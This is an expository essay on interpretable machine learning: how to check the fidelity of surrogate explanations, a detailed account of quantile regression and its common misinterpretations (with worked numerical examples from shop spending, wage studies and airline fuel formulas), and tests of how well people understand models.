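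*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that approximate explanations can still help doctors predict how a system behaves and notice when it is wrong. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced it. Those highlights are not linear surrogates, and the paper acknowledges other studies in which explanations made people and AI perform worse together. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that an explanation does not have to be exact to be useful.

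The original LIME paper shows one way to use an inexact explanation safely. A classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on new posts from the same collection. LIME's explanation for one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues then counted words in the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the posts, and that 99 percent of those were about atheism. The explanation gave them reason to suspect a problem, and the count, which did not depend on the surrogate, showed that the data had a serious flaw.

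### What to report with a surrogate

Rudin's argument about the tenth of cases a surrogate gets wrong is strongest when nobody knows where the errors are. Suppose the model that computes x² approves every case with an output of at least 0.5. The surrogate is never too low and never more than 0.01 too high, so the two can disagree only when the model's output is between 0.49 and 0.5. They do disagree for x between 0.700 and 0.707, which is 0.7 percent of evenly spread cases. If a bank reported only "99.3 percent agreement", no applicant could be certain that the surrogate gives the same decision as the model. If it also reported the largest error, most applicants could be certain.

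When a model's formula is unknown, the analyst has to estimate the surrogate's error by sampling. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures local fidelity as the root-mean-square error over 50,000 invented cases within a stated radius. This gives a good estimate of the typical error, but a large error in a small area may barely change the average. A useful report would add the largest error found, the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the model disagree, and where those disagreements lie. It should also give the same figures for real cases, because a surrogate can match the model well on invented combinations of inputs and poorly on those that occur. Coverage should be checked against real cases too, since a wide radius may contain few actual customers.

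None of these figures tests the slopes. An analyst can test them by changing one input by an amount that matters to the user, such as 5 points of debt ratio, and comparing how far the two models' outputs move. For the x² surrogate and an increase of 0.1, the changes in output differ by up to 0.01. That is small compared with the range of outputs, but near zero it is as large as the change in x² itself. The analyst should also report how much the coefficients vary with new samples or a different neighbourhood. Sokol and Flach warn that surrogates can mislead if users get a false impression of their fidelity, and a single high score can easily create that impression.

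Some surrogates avoid the problem because they are proven to match the original. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe "born-again trees", a method published by Vidal and Schiffer in 2020 that converts a random forest or a set of boosted trees into the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. Such a surrogate never disagrees with the original, so Rudin's main objection does not apply, although Rudin could fairly reply that the company no longer needs the original. The smallest equivalent tree may also be too large to read. Finding it is computationally hard, in the same sense as some of the questions about GAMs, and so is checking whether a given tree matches a given forest.

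An analyst can reduce the work by requiring an exact match only in part of the input space. If the surrogate matches the original for every combination of values in a box around one case, it also gives the exact effect of any change inside the box. Vidal and Ferry also mention requiring a match only on plausible inputs. This makes sense for reproducing outputs but is riskier for explaining them, because when inputs are correlated, a surrogate can match the original on every plausible case and still attribute an effect to the wrong input.

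LIMEtree offers a narrower guarantee for pictures. It fits a small decision tree that splits on whether a given patch is visible. Among the pictures that reach each leaf, it finds the one with the fewest hidden patches and replaces the tree's estimate with the original model's output for that picture. The tree then matches the model exactly on those pictures, but not necessarily on others that reach the same leaf.

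A company can also let the simple model make some of the decisions. In the hybrid models that Vidal and Ferry describe, a short list of rules decides the cases in a clearly defined region, and a complex model decides the rest. If the rules cover 70 percent of applicants, the reasons given to those applicants are exact, because the rules decided their cases. The complex model, which nobody can read, still decides the other 30 percent, and any surrogate for it needs the same checks.

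## What one quantile regression says

The value that a quantile regression predicts for cases with the same inputs is called the conditional quantile. In the basic form of the method, it is a linear function of the inputs:

Q_τ(y | x) = b(τ) + w₁(τ)x₁ + … + wₙ(τ)xₙ

The analyst chooses the quantile level τ before fitting, such as 0.9 to estimate the value below which nine in ten outcomes fall. The result is a single linear formula that a person can work through as easily as any other linear model of the same size.

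### The loss that produces a quantile

Ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, which leads to the average. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, used a different loss, which treats predictions that are too low and too high unequally. If u is the outcome minus the prediction, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τ × u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u < 0

With τ = 0.9, each dollar by which a prediction is too low adds 0.90 to the loss, and each dollar by which it is too high adds only 0.10. Minimizing the loss therefore favors high predictions.

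To see why the best prediction is exactly the quantile, suppose there are no inputs, so the model predicts the same value a for everyone. Let F(a) be the share of outcomes below a. Raising a by a small amount δ makes the prediction worse for the outcomes below it and better for those above it, so the average loss changes by

δ × [(1 − τ) × F(a) − τ × (1 − F(a))] = δ × [F(a) − τ]

Raising a reduces the loss when F(a) is less than τ and increases it when F(a) is greater than τ, so the loss is lowest where F(a) equals τ, which defines the quantile.

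Suppose five customers spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 dollars, and τ is 0.75:

| Prediction | Loss from customers who spent more | Loss from customers who spent less | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| 40 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 62.5 |

The best prediction is 40, and all five customers count towards it. If the biggest spender had spent 1,000 dollars instead of 100, every total would be 675 higher and 40 would still be best. The average, however, would rise from 40 to 220. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) explains that outcomes can move on either side of a quantile without changing it, provided they do not cross it.

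With inputs, the analyst minimizes the same loss over all linear formulas. If the formula has a constant, about a share τ of the cases falls below the fitted line. For 1,000 customers, one input and τ = 0.9, Koenker's bounds imply that between 898 and 900 customers lie strictly below the line, unless more than two lie exactly on it. Minimizing absolute errors, the special case τ = 0.5, goes back to the eighteenth century. Koenker knows of no one who had thought of using other levels in regression before he and Bassett began their work in the mid-1970s.

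A line fitted for τ = 0.9 has 90 percent of the data below it overall, but this holds at every value of the input only if the true quantiles are linear. Wenz (2019), in *What Quantile Regression Does and Doesn't Do*, simulated an outcome of 6x − x² plus noise and fitted straight lines. The line for τ = 0.9 had a slope of 4, although the true slope is 6 where x is 0 and 2 where x is 2. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) mentions that such a line is commonly interpreted as the best linear approximation to the true quantiles. Anyone who wants the curve has to add a term for it to the formula, as in ordinary regression.

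### Why it is not a regression on part of the data

Quantile regression fits quantiles of the conditional distribution. The guide by Hall and colleagues says this, but a few paragraphs earlier it wrongly describes the method as fitting a linear model "to different percentiles of your training data". It recommends the method to businesses that want one model for low-value customers and another for high-value ones. Huber and colleagues repeat the wrong description and add the word "subsets" in brackets.

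Statisticians have long warned against this misunderstanding. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Koenker, who in 2001 called it a "faulty notion" that quantile regression can be done by dividing the outcomes into subsets and running an ordinary regression on each. The documentation for SAS, a statistics program, warns that this approach can have disastrous results, for example when the data include outliers.

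A small example shows what goes wrong. Five customers visit a shop once a month and five visit six times:

| Customers | Amounts spent | Average of all five | Average of those who spent over 22 | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 15 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Six visits | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 25 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Difference per extra visit | 2 at every rank | 2 | 1 | 1 |

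Each frequent visitor spends 10 dollars more than the occasional visitor of the same rank, so an extra visit goes with 2 more dollars at every quantile and on average. But an analyst who splits the customers by spending and fits a regression to each half gets a slope of 1 in both. The slope is too low among the high spenders because only one occasional visitor, the most extravagant, spends more than 22 dollars, and the analyst compares this person with three of the five frequent visitors. It is also too low among the low spenders, because the only frequent visitors left are the thrifty ones.

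Splitting the customers by an input, such as age or region, would not cause this problem. The shop could also use the resulting model, because it knows a new customer's region. If it split customers by spending, it could not tell whether to use the formula for high spenders or the one for low spenders, because it does not know what a new customer will spend. In quantile regression, every formula applies to every customer, and the choice of quantile level depends on the question being asked.

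### A high quantile is not a high outcome

Suppose a customer's monthly spending y depends on the number of visits x according to

y = 10 + 2x + (1 + 0.5x) × e

where e has a standard normal distribution and stands for everything else that affects spending. Frequent visitors spend more on average, and their spending also varies more. The 90th percentile of e is 1.28, so the 90th percentile of spending among customers with x visits is

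10 + 2x + (1 + 0.5x) × 1.28 = 11.28 + 2.64x

The slope at τ = 0.9 is therefore 2.64. At τ = 0.1, e is −1.28 and the slope is 1.36.

| Visits | 10th percentile of spending | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 30.0 | 37.7 |

"High" in this regression means high for someone with the same inputs. A customer at the 10th percentile among those with ten visits spends 22.3 dollars, while one at the 90th percentile among those with one visit spends 13.9 dollars. If half the shop's customers visit once and half visit ten times, the first customer is at about the 55th percentile of all customers and the second is at about the 45th. A manager who followed the guide and used 2.64 as the slope for high-value customers would therefore be applying it to many people who spend very little.

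The gap can be larger. In one of Wenz's simulated datasets, the 90th percentile among cases with x = −2 was about the 33rd percentile of all cases. Wenz wrote the paper to correct a 2014 introduction to quantile regression for developmental psychologists, which had confused the two kinds of percentile. Wenz also lists later studies that copied the mistake.

In 2010, the sociologists Budig and Hodges reported in the *American Sociological Review* that women's wage penalty for becoming mothers was about 13 percent at the 5th percentile of wages and 2.5 percent at the 95th. They concluded that the lowest-paid mothers lose the largest share of their pay. Killewald and Bearak (2014), in *Is the Motherhood Penalty Larger for Low-Wage Women?*, objected that because the regression controlled for age and other characteristics, a "low" wage was one that was low for a woman with those characteristics,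 not necessarily low among all women.

The study had also subtracted each woman's own average from the logarithm of her wages. Killewald and Bearak illustrate the effect with two invented women. Allison earns $42.52, $54.60 and $70.11 an hour in three successive years, and Jennifer earns $5.75, $7.39 and $9.49. After the subtraction their figures are identical, so Allison's $42.52 counts as a low wage and Jennifer's $9.49 as a high one.

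### What the coefficient says about a person

Without further assumptions about people, the coefficient of 2.64 means only that the 90th percentile of spending is 2.64 dollars higher among customers with eleven visits than among customers with ten. Wenz describes this as a change in the distribution of outcomes. The coefficient compares the two groups at the same percentile, and the customers at that percentile are different people in each group.

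If e is a fixed trait, such as a taste for expensive food, a customer keeps the same rank among people with the same number of visits. Economists call this assumption rank invariance or rank preservation. Under this assumption, a customer who is now at the 90th percentile would spend 2.64 dollars more after one more visit.

But e could also be luck that changes from month to month. In that case, a customer who spent 37.7 dollars in a month with ten visits will spend 32 dollars on average in the next month, with eleven visits and a new value of e, which is 5.7 less. One month's spending data would look the same in both cases, and so would every quantile regression fitted to them. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether the statement about the person is true, however many customers they include.

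An experiment does not fully solve this problem. Wenz imagines a training programme for test anxiety that lowers average anxiety by 1 point but raises the 90th percentile by 0.3. If students keep their ranks, the programme makes the most anxious students slightly more anxious, and a school should probably not offer it to them. If ranks change, those students may have improved while some calm students became anxious. Koenker notes that researchers almost never observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so they can compare only the two distributions.

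Wenz also accepts a weaker assumption, rank similarity, under which people may change ranks but not systematically. This can be enough for a statement about a group. According to *Smoothed instrumental variables quantile regression* (2023), the coefficients then still give the quantile of outcomes that the population would have if everyone had the same value of x. That quantile can be read as a particular person's outcome only under rank invariance.

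Whether ranks are stable depends on what is being measured. A person's height relative to others of the same age and sex probably changes slowly, while a shopper's spending in a given month may have a large random part. Repeated measurements of the same people can help an analyst judge how stable the ranks are, but the coefficient contains no information about this.

### What it says about the whole population

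A shop owner might instead want to know how the 90th percentile of all customers' spending would change if everyone made one more visit. For the average, an ordinary linear regression gives the answer directly. If one more visit raises average spending by 2 dollars in every group, it raises the overall average by 2 dollars. Quantiles do not combine this way, because a group's 90th percentile usually differs from the population's.

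Two shops can have the same coefficient at τ = 0.9, 2.64, and still differ in how much one more visit by every customer would raise the 90th percentile of spending across all customers. In the first shop, half the customers make one visit and half make ten, and the 90th percentile is about 35 dollars. Hardly any occasional visitor spends that much, so it is the 80th percentile among the frequent visitors, and one more visit by everyone would raise it by the slope at τ = 0.8, which is 2.4. In the second shop, only 5 percent of customers make ten visits. The 90th percentile there is about 14 dollars, near the 95th percentile of the occasional visitors, and it would rise by 2.8.

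*Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) proves the general result that the effect on a population quantile is a weighted average of effects on conditional quantiles. Each group's effect is taken at the quantile level where the population quantile falls within that group, and groups with more people close to the population quantile get more weight. *Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (Alejo, Galvao and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to estimate effects on population quantiles from ordinary quantile regression coefficients.

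Firpo and colleagues themselves proposed a simpler method. They replace each person's outcome with

q + (τ − 1{y ≤ q}) / f(q)

where q is the population's τ quantile, 1{y ≤ q} is 1 for people at or below it and 0 for everyone else, and f(q) is the density of outcomes at q. The new variable has only two values, one for people above q and one for the rest. In the simplest version of the method, the analyst then runs an ordinary linear regression on it. The coefficient shows how an input changes the share of people above q, converted into the unit of the outcome. Suppose 2 percent of customers fall within each dollar of spending near q, and a change lifts 4 percent of customers past q. The quantile then has to rise by about 2 dollars to leave the same share above it.

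This calculation assumes that the distribution of spending for a given number of visits stays the same when people's visits change. The assumption fails if the shop gets extra visits by handing out vouchers to people who buy only milk. *Interpreting Unconditional Quantile Regression with Conditional Independence* (2020) uses a condition of this kind as a central part of its discussion of when the result counts as the effect of a policy.

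Controlling for additional inputs can widen the gap between the two kinds of quantile. Wenz simulated the effect of an extracurricular activity on maths scores. Students from the ethnic majority were more likely to take part and also scored higher, so a fair comparison had to control for ethnicity. Another input helped predict scores but was not needed for a fair comparison. The table compares estimates of the activity's effect on the 10th percentile. The true effect is the difference between the 10th percentile if all students took part and the 10th percentile if none did.

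| Inputs besides the activity | True effect at the 10th percentile | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Ethnicity and the further input | 0.17 | −0.03 |

Adding the harmless extra input changed the sign of the quantile regression's estimate, although an ordinary regression estimated the average effect correctly with or without it. The quantile regression estimated a different quantity each time, because adding an input changes the group within which a score counts as low. A method that Firpo published in 2007 was correct in both cases. It weights students so that participants and non-participants have a similar mix of the other inputs, then compares the quantiles of the two groups.

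Killewald and Bearak used the 2009 method to re-examine the motherhood penalty. When they repeated the original analysis as closely as they could, the penalty fell from 20 percent at the 5th percentile to 6 percent at the 95th. With population quantiles, it was 8 percent at the 5th percentile, 13 percent at the median and zero at the 95th. They concluded that the penalty is largest for women in the middle of the wage distribution.

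Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2022), in *Quantile regression estimands and models*, argue that this correction also contained a misreading. The 2009 method shows how the distribution of all women's wages would change if more women were mothers, while the debate was about how much mothers at different wage levels lose. In one of their simulations, a treatment gives a randomly chosen third of the population exactly 4 points each. The population's 5th percentile rises by 0.8 and its 95th by 2.0. Reading these figures as individual gains would wrongly suggest that the treatment favoured people at the top.

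Borgen and colleagues then compared the 2009 method with methods designed for the second question, using the same survey of American women. The results for motherhood were similar, so Killewald and Bearak's conclusion probably holds. The two kinds of method gave very different results for the effects of family background and past unemployment. An analyst therefore has to know which question a method addresses before using its coefficients, and cannot tell this from the coefficients alone.

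### The four objections to linear models

These errors differ from the ones Huber and colleagues describe. A manager can correctly calculate 11.28 + 2.64 × 10 = 37.7 and still be wrong about whose spending the result describes. In Räz's terms, someone who treats a high quantile level as a group of high spenders misunderstands the model itself, while whether people keep their ranks is a question about the world. The first mistake supports the critics' main point that doing a model's arithmetic is not the same as understanding it, though the critics made a version of that mistake themselves.

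Their four objections to linear models also apply to every single quantile regression, though with some differences.

An input's unit affects its coefficient just as in ordinary regression, but changing the scale of the outcome causes fewer problems. SAS's documentation points out that the 90th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 90th percentile, so an analyst can model the logarithm of spending and convert the prediction back into dollars exactly. The same conversion would give the wrong answer for an average.

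**Correlated inputs.** Correlation between inputs makes the coefficients uncertain at every quantile level. The uncertainty is often larger than in ordinary regression, because when outcomes are normally distributed, estimates far from the median are less precise. In one of Wenz's simulations, with 1,000 cases and equally variable outcomes everywhere, the typical error in a slope was 0.11 for ordinary regression and 0.19 for quantile regression at τ = 0.9. When outcomes are equally variable everywhere, correlation multiplies both errors by the same factor.

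The objection that a model adds up unlike quantities is fairly weak when the outcome has a familiar unit, as with the model of house prices. A prediction that nine in ten similar patients will leave hospital within twelve days has a clear meaning, even if the inputs are very different quantities.

Each input added to a quantile regression lengthens the formula and narrows the comparison group. If the number of visits is the only input, "the 90th percentile among similar customers" refers to a group the shop can find in its records. With twenty inputs, there may be no other customer with the same values. The percentile then describes a hypothetical group, and the estimate depends on the linear formula being right for combinations of inputs that the shop has seen once or never.

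## Reading a family of quantile regressions together

An analyst who fits quantile regressions at several levels can see how the spread of outcomes changes with the inputs. In the shop example, where a customer with x visits spends 10 + 2x + (1 + 0.5x) × e, the true lines are:

| Quantile level τ | Intercept | Slope for visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.72 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 | 9.33 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
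| 0.75 | 10.67 | 2.34 |
| 0.9 | 11.28 | 2.64 |

The new information is in the differences between rows. Subtracting the 10th percentile from the 90th gives 2.56 + 1.28x, so the gap widens by 1.28 dollars with each additional visit.

Analysts usually plot each coefficient against τ, with a band for its uncertainty. A flat line means the input moves every percentile by the same amount, so the spread stays the same. A rising line means the spread grows with the input. Judging skew requires comparing the parts of the plot below and above the median. Here the coefficient rises by 0.64 on each side, so both tails lengthen equally. If it rose by 0.2 below the median and 1.5 above it, extra visits would mostly stretch the upper tail.

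*Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure* (Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2004) includes such plots for log weekly wages among American men in their forties. In the 1980 census, the coefficient on schooling was low and nearly the same at every τ. By 2000 it was higher and rose with τ, especially above the median, so wages were more unequal among men with more schooling. An ordinary regression gives only one schooling coefficient per census, so it would not have shown the rise with τ.

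### How much there is to read

A model with 20 inputs has 21 coefficients at each quantile level, including the intercept, so nine levels give 189 coefficients. These fit in 21 plots that are each easy to read, but a plot shows only how one input changes the spread. To find out how widely spending varies among customers like a particular person, a reader has to calculate predictions from at least two of the nine formulas.

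Some families can be described with fewer numbers. In the shop, visits shift spending by 2 and stretch it by 0.5, and these two numbers give the slope at every level once the distribution of e is known. Statisticians call this a location-scale model. With 20 inputs, it needs 42 numbers plus the distribution of e. Many datasets fit neither this form nor the simpler one in which each input's slope is the same at every level. *Global quantile regression* (Mrkvička, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2023) describes tests for both forms that Koenker and Xiao published in 2002.

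### Crossing

A 90th percentile cannot be lower than a 10th percentile, but the fitted lines can cross when an analyst fits each level separately. Straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere. The shop's lines for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 meet at x = −2, where both equal 6. At x = −4, the fitted 90th percentile is 0.72 and the fitted 10th is 3.28. This does no harm in the shop, because the number of visits cannot be negative. If x were the temperature in degrees Celsius, the same lines would cross at an ordinary winter temperature.

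Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024) point out in *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* that separately fitted quantile lines keep their order at the average values of the inputs. The lines therefore cross in unusual cases, where data are often scarce.

*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes two causes of crossing. One is random error in the estimates, which matters less as the sample grows. The other is a formula with the wrong shape, which more data will not fix. For example, the true gap between two percentiles might shrink quickly at first and then level off at a small positive value. Straight lines that follow the early decline will keep converging and may cross. The paper treats such crossing as a clear sign of a wrong formula and recommends a more flexible one.

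### Two repairs

The simplest repair, called rearrangement, is to sort the predictions for each case. If the fitted 80th and 90th percentiles for a customer are 31 and 30 dollars, sorting makes them 30 and 31. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the total error across all levels, measured against the true percentiles. If the true values are 30 and 32, sorting reduces the total error from 3 dollars to 1.

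Sorting doesn't change the coefficients, so they no longer describe the predictions where the lines are out of order. With only two levels, the sorted 90th percentile is whichever line is higher, so it is piecewise linear with a knot at the crossing. In the temperature version of the example, its slope is 2.64 above −2 degrees and 1.36 below, but the table of coefficients still gives 2.64 for all temperatures.

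The other repair is to fit all the levels at once and forbid crossing. Szendrei and colleagues explain a version that Bondell and colleagues proposed in 2010. It first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the fitted gap between the 80th and 90th percentiles is then

3 + 2 × visits − 2 × age − 1.5 × distance

This gap is smallest for the oldest, most distant customer with the fewest visits, where it is 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5. The lines cross there, so the software has to find other coefficients, whose negative terms add up to no more than the constant in absolute value. Applying this condition to each pair of neighbouring levels rules out crossing for every combination of inputs within their ranges, including combinations that no customer has.

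Unlike sorting, this method changes the coefficients, which then describe the final predictions exactly. But Szendrei and colleagues show that the condition works by limiting how far slopes can differ between neighbouring levels. They add a setting, α, that controls the condition's strength. When α is 0, the condition has no effect. A value of 1 gives the 2010 method, and very high values force each input's slope to be the same at all levels. They applied the method with this setting to household energy bills and fruit and vegetable consumption in nine English regions, choosing α by how well the model predicted cases left out of the fitting. The best value was around 1 in seven of the regions.

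A flat coefficient plot is weaker evidence that an input leaves the spread unchanged when the model is constrained, because the constraint may have flattened the plot. Showing the unconstrained coefficients alongside would let readers check whether it did.

### Why slopes at different levels may not be comparable

If the true percentiles are curved, a straight line can only approximate them, and the lines for different levels may approximate different parts of the curve. Angrist and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the line for level τ minimizes the average of

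w_τ(x) × (line at x − true quantile at x)²

The weight w_τ(x) is roughly half the density of outcomes around the true quantile, because the loss depends on how many outcomes lie between the line and the true quantile. Where outcomes are sparse, the line can be far from the true quantile without adding much to the loss.

Suppose an input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and that both the 10th and the 90th percentile rise by 5 at the first step and by 3 at the second. The gap between them is constant, so the input has no effect on it. Outcomes near the 10th percentile are sparse when the input is 2, however, and outcomes near the 90th are sparse when it is 0:

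| Level | Weight at 0 | Weight at 1 | Weight at 2 | Slope of best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| τ = 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 |

On a coefficient plot, the slope would fall from 4.33 to 3.67, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the input narrows the spread.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Angrist and colleagues compared the fitted lines with percentiles they estimated directly for each combination of schooling, experience and race. This table shows the average gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of log wages:

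| Census | High school, direct | High school, lines | College, direct | College, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| 1990 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 2000 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.57 |

In 1980, the direct estimates put wages at the 90th percentile at about 3.0 times those at the 10th among high school graduates and 3.5 times among college graduates. The lines show almost no difference between the two groups, which agrees with the flat coefficient plot for that year. Yet over all men, the lines gave an average log wage gap of 1.19, compared with a direct estimate of 1.20. The weights varied little with schooling in these data, so the main problem was probably that the lines were straight, rather than that each quantile level had its own weights.

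### Testing whether two slopes differ

It isn't enough to check whether the uncertainty bands at two levels overlap. Both estimates come from the same data, so their errors are correlated. If the model is correct and outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the correlation in large samples is

(τ₁ − τ₁τ₂) / √(τ₁(1 − τ₁) × τ₂(1 − τ₂)), where τ₁ is the lower level

This correlation between the slope estimates is 0.82 for levels 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.11 for levels 0.1 and 0.9. If the slopes at 0.5 and 0.6 each have a standard error of 0.10, the standard error of their difference is 0.06, whereas treating them as independent would give 0.14. Comparing separate confidence bands can therefore miss a real difference between neighbouring levels.

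Looking at many levels creates the opposite risk. Nine levels form 36 pairs, and an analyst who picks the most different pair after seeing the plot will often find a difference that is due to chance. Mrkvička and colleagues note that the bands on these plots are usually pointwise, meaning that each is valid for one level considered alone. A simultaneous band covers the whole line with the stated confidence. For the schooling coefficients, the simultaneous 95 percent bands of Angrist and colleagues extended 3.70 to 3.99 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise band. No horizontal line fit inside the band for either 1990 or 2000, so they could reject a constant slope in both years. Bands calculated by assuming the straight-line model was correct would have been 23 to 32 percent narrower.

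Mrkvička and colleagues test whether an input has an effect at any quantile level. They shuffle the data to imitate an input with no effect, refit the model at every level, and repeat this many times. The coefficients from the shuffled data form an envelope, and there is evidence of an effect at the levels where the real coefficients fall outside it. The method does not test whether the slopes at two levels differ. A coefficient may lie outside the envelope at 0.9 and inside it at 0.1 only because the estimate at 0.1 is less precise.

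Even a correct test only compares the slopes of the fitted lines. With enough data, the slopes of 4.33 and 3.67 above would differ significantly, although the input affects both percentiles equally. An analyst also has to check whether straight lines fit.

### A curve for every input at every level

An additive quantile model replaces each coefficient with a curve, as a GAM does, and has a separate set of curves for each quantile level. If the curves can follow the true percentiles closely, little error remains for the weights to distort. *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to fit such models for the French electricity company EDF. EDF's planners mostly need the tails of the demand distribution, because producing too little and too much have very different costs.

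*qgam* (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2020), which presents the software, includes an example on the average evening electricity demand of 247 households in Sydney. The model is fitted at five quantile levels τ from 0.1 to 0.9, and its inputs include the time, the temperature, the day of the year and the previous day's demand. Each plot shows the five curves for one input. The coefficient on the previous day's demand rises with τ, so high demand one day goes with more variable demand the next.

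The curves are harder to compare than coefficients because the software centres each one separately. Suppose the intercepts for the 90th and 10th percentiles are 10 apart, and at some temperature the 90th-percentile curve is at −3 and the 10th-percentile curve is at +1. The curves are in the wrong order on the plot, but the predicted percentiles are still 10 − 4 = 6 apart if the other inputs contribute nothing. In a dataset on motorcycle accidents, Fasiolo and colleagues found that the five centred curves crossed, but the predicted percentiles never did within the range of the data. Crossed curves therefore show only that the spread there is smaller than average.

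Fasiolo and colleagues also compare late January with about the end of April. In January, the day-of-year curve is higher for the 90th percentile than for the 10th, and in April the order is reversed. They conclude that demand is more skewed towards high values in January. These two curves show only that the spread is larger in January than in April, and judging the skew also requires the median curve.

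True crossing remains possible because the software fits each level independently. Sorting also works here, according to *Quantile Processes for Semi and Nonparametric Regression* (2016), but after sorting, the plotted curves no longer match the predictions everywhere. With 20 inputs and nine levels, the model has 180 curves. Each level is as readable as any GAM with 20 curves, but to see how an input affects the spread, a reader must compare the distances between nine curves along their whole length.

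### Short formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula instead of fitting coefficients in a fixed one. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and records the most accurate one of each length. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst (2025) applied this method to the quantile loss in *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles*. They tested it on 122 datasets with noisy outcomes, with separate searches for the median and the 90th percentile. In the table, loss is the quantile loss divided by the range of outcomes, and coverage error is the difference between τ and the share of new cases at or below the prediction.

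| Model | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.9 | Coverage error, τ = 0.9 | Average size, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic formula | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 9.9 |
| Decision tree | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 210.8 |
| Linear | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.287 | 19.6 |
| LightGBM | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.039 | – |

The formulas were the most accurate on average, though Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst found that tree-based models often did better on large datasets. The linear models' average miss of 29 percentage points on new cases looks suspiciously large, since about 90 percent of the training cases lie below such a line. Overfitting could explain it on small datasets with many inputs, but there may also have been a problem with how the linear models were fitted.

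The sizes are not fully comparable either. A formula's size is the number of symbols in it, plus extra points for operations such as division and logarithms, while a linear model's size is just the number of inputs plus one for the constant. Under the formula rule, a linear model with 20 inputs would score 81 instead of 21. The software also limited formulas to a size of 20, which is part of the reason they are short. Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst acknowledge that size is only a proxy for interpretability.

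They also modelled the fuel use, in kilograms, of an airline's Boeing 777 flights:

median = 7.216 × D + 0.003 × D × (P + 0.045 × D − 7.22 × W) + 1676.6

90th percentile = 2360.4 × S² + D × (P + 2126.03) / (238.2 × S + 0.45 × W)

D is the distance in kilometres, P the number of passengers, W the wind and S a "speeding factor" of at least 1. Since S appears only in the formula for the 90th percentile, where it is squared, Oude Hoekstra and den Hengst conclude that speeding leads to extreme fuel use. But S is also in the denominator. For a flight of 8,000 kilometres with 300 passengers and no wind, the formulas give:

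| Speeding factor | Median (kg) | 90th percentile (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 75,245 | 83,839 |
| 1.05 | 75,245 | 80,201 |
| 1.15 | 75,245 | 73,973 |

With 300 passengers and no wind, the predicted 90th percentile falls as the speeding factor rises on any flight longer than about 460 kilometres, which is the opposite of the published interpretation. The two formulas also cross at a factor of about 1.13, although the exact point is uncertain because the published constants are rounded. The speeding factor is also hard to interpret because, by its definition, a value above 1 can mean that a plane left late and flew fast, or that it left early and flew slowly.

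Both formulas fit on one line, yet their developers still seem to have misread one of them. Reading them as a pair is harder because they have no matching coefficients to plot against τ. Speeding may have a small effect on typical flights even though S is absent from the median formula, since the search favours short formulas and could have dropped it. To see how the spread of fuel use changes with distance, a reader has to subtract one formula from the other, and the result is longer than either.

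## What people understand when they read these models

The airline fuel formulas show that a model's length does not reliably predict how well people understand it. Showing people the model and then testing them on it measures their understanding more directly.

### Comprehension as a test score

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based a test of comprehensibility on reading comprehension exercises for schoolchildren. They define comprehensibility as people's average accuracy on new cases after a brief look at the model, a definition that Kovalerchuk and colleagues endorse. The score depends on both the model and the people tested, so the same pricing model might score well among actuaries and badly among their customers.

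Muggleton and colleagues tested the idea on short logic programs. In one experiment, 22 students tried to work out the rule behind examples from an invented chemistry problem, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the rule that a computer had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Five of the seven were yes-or-no questions, so guessing on those would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

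In another experiment, 78 students read programs that defined family relations. They understood programs with familiar words such as "mother" better than programs with meaningless labels. This supports Kovalerchuk and colleagues' complaint about explanations in terms foreign to the user. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people also understood learned rules better when they were taught the concepts in order of increasing complexity.

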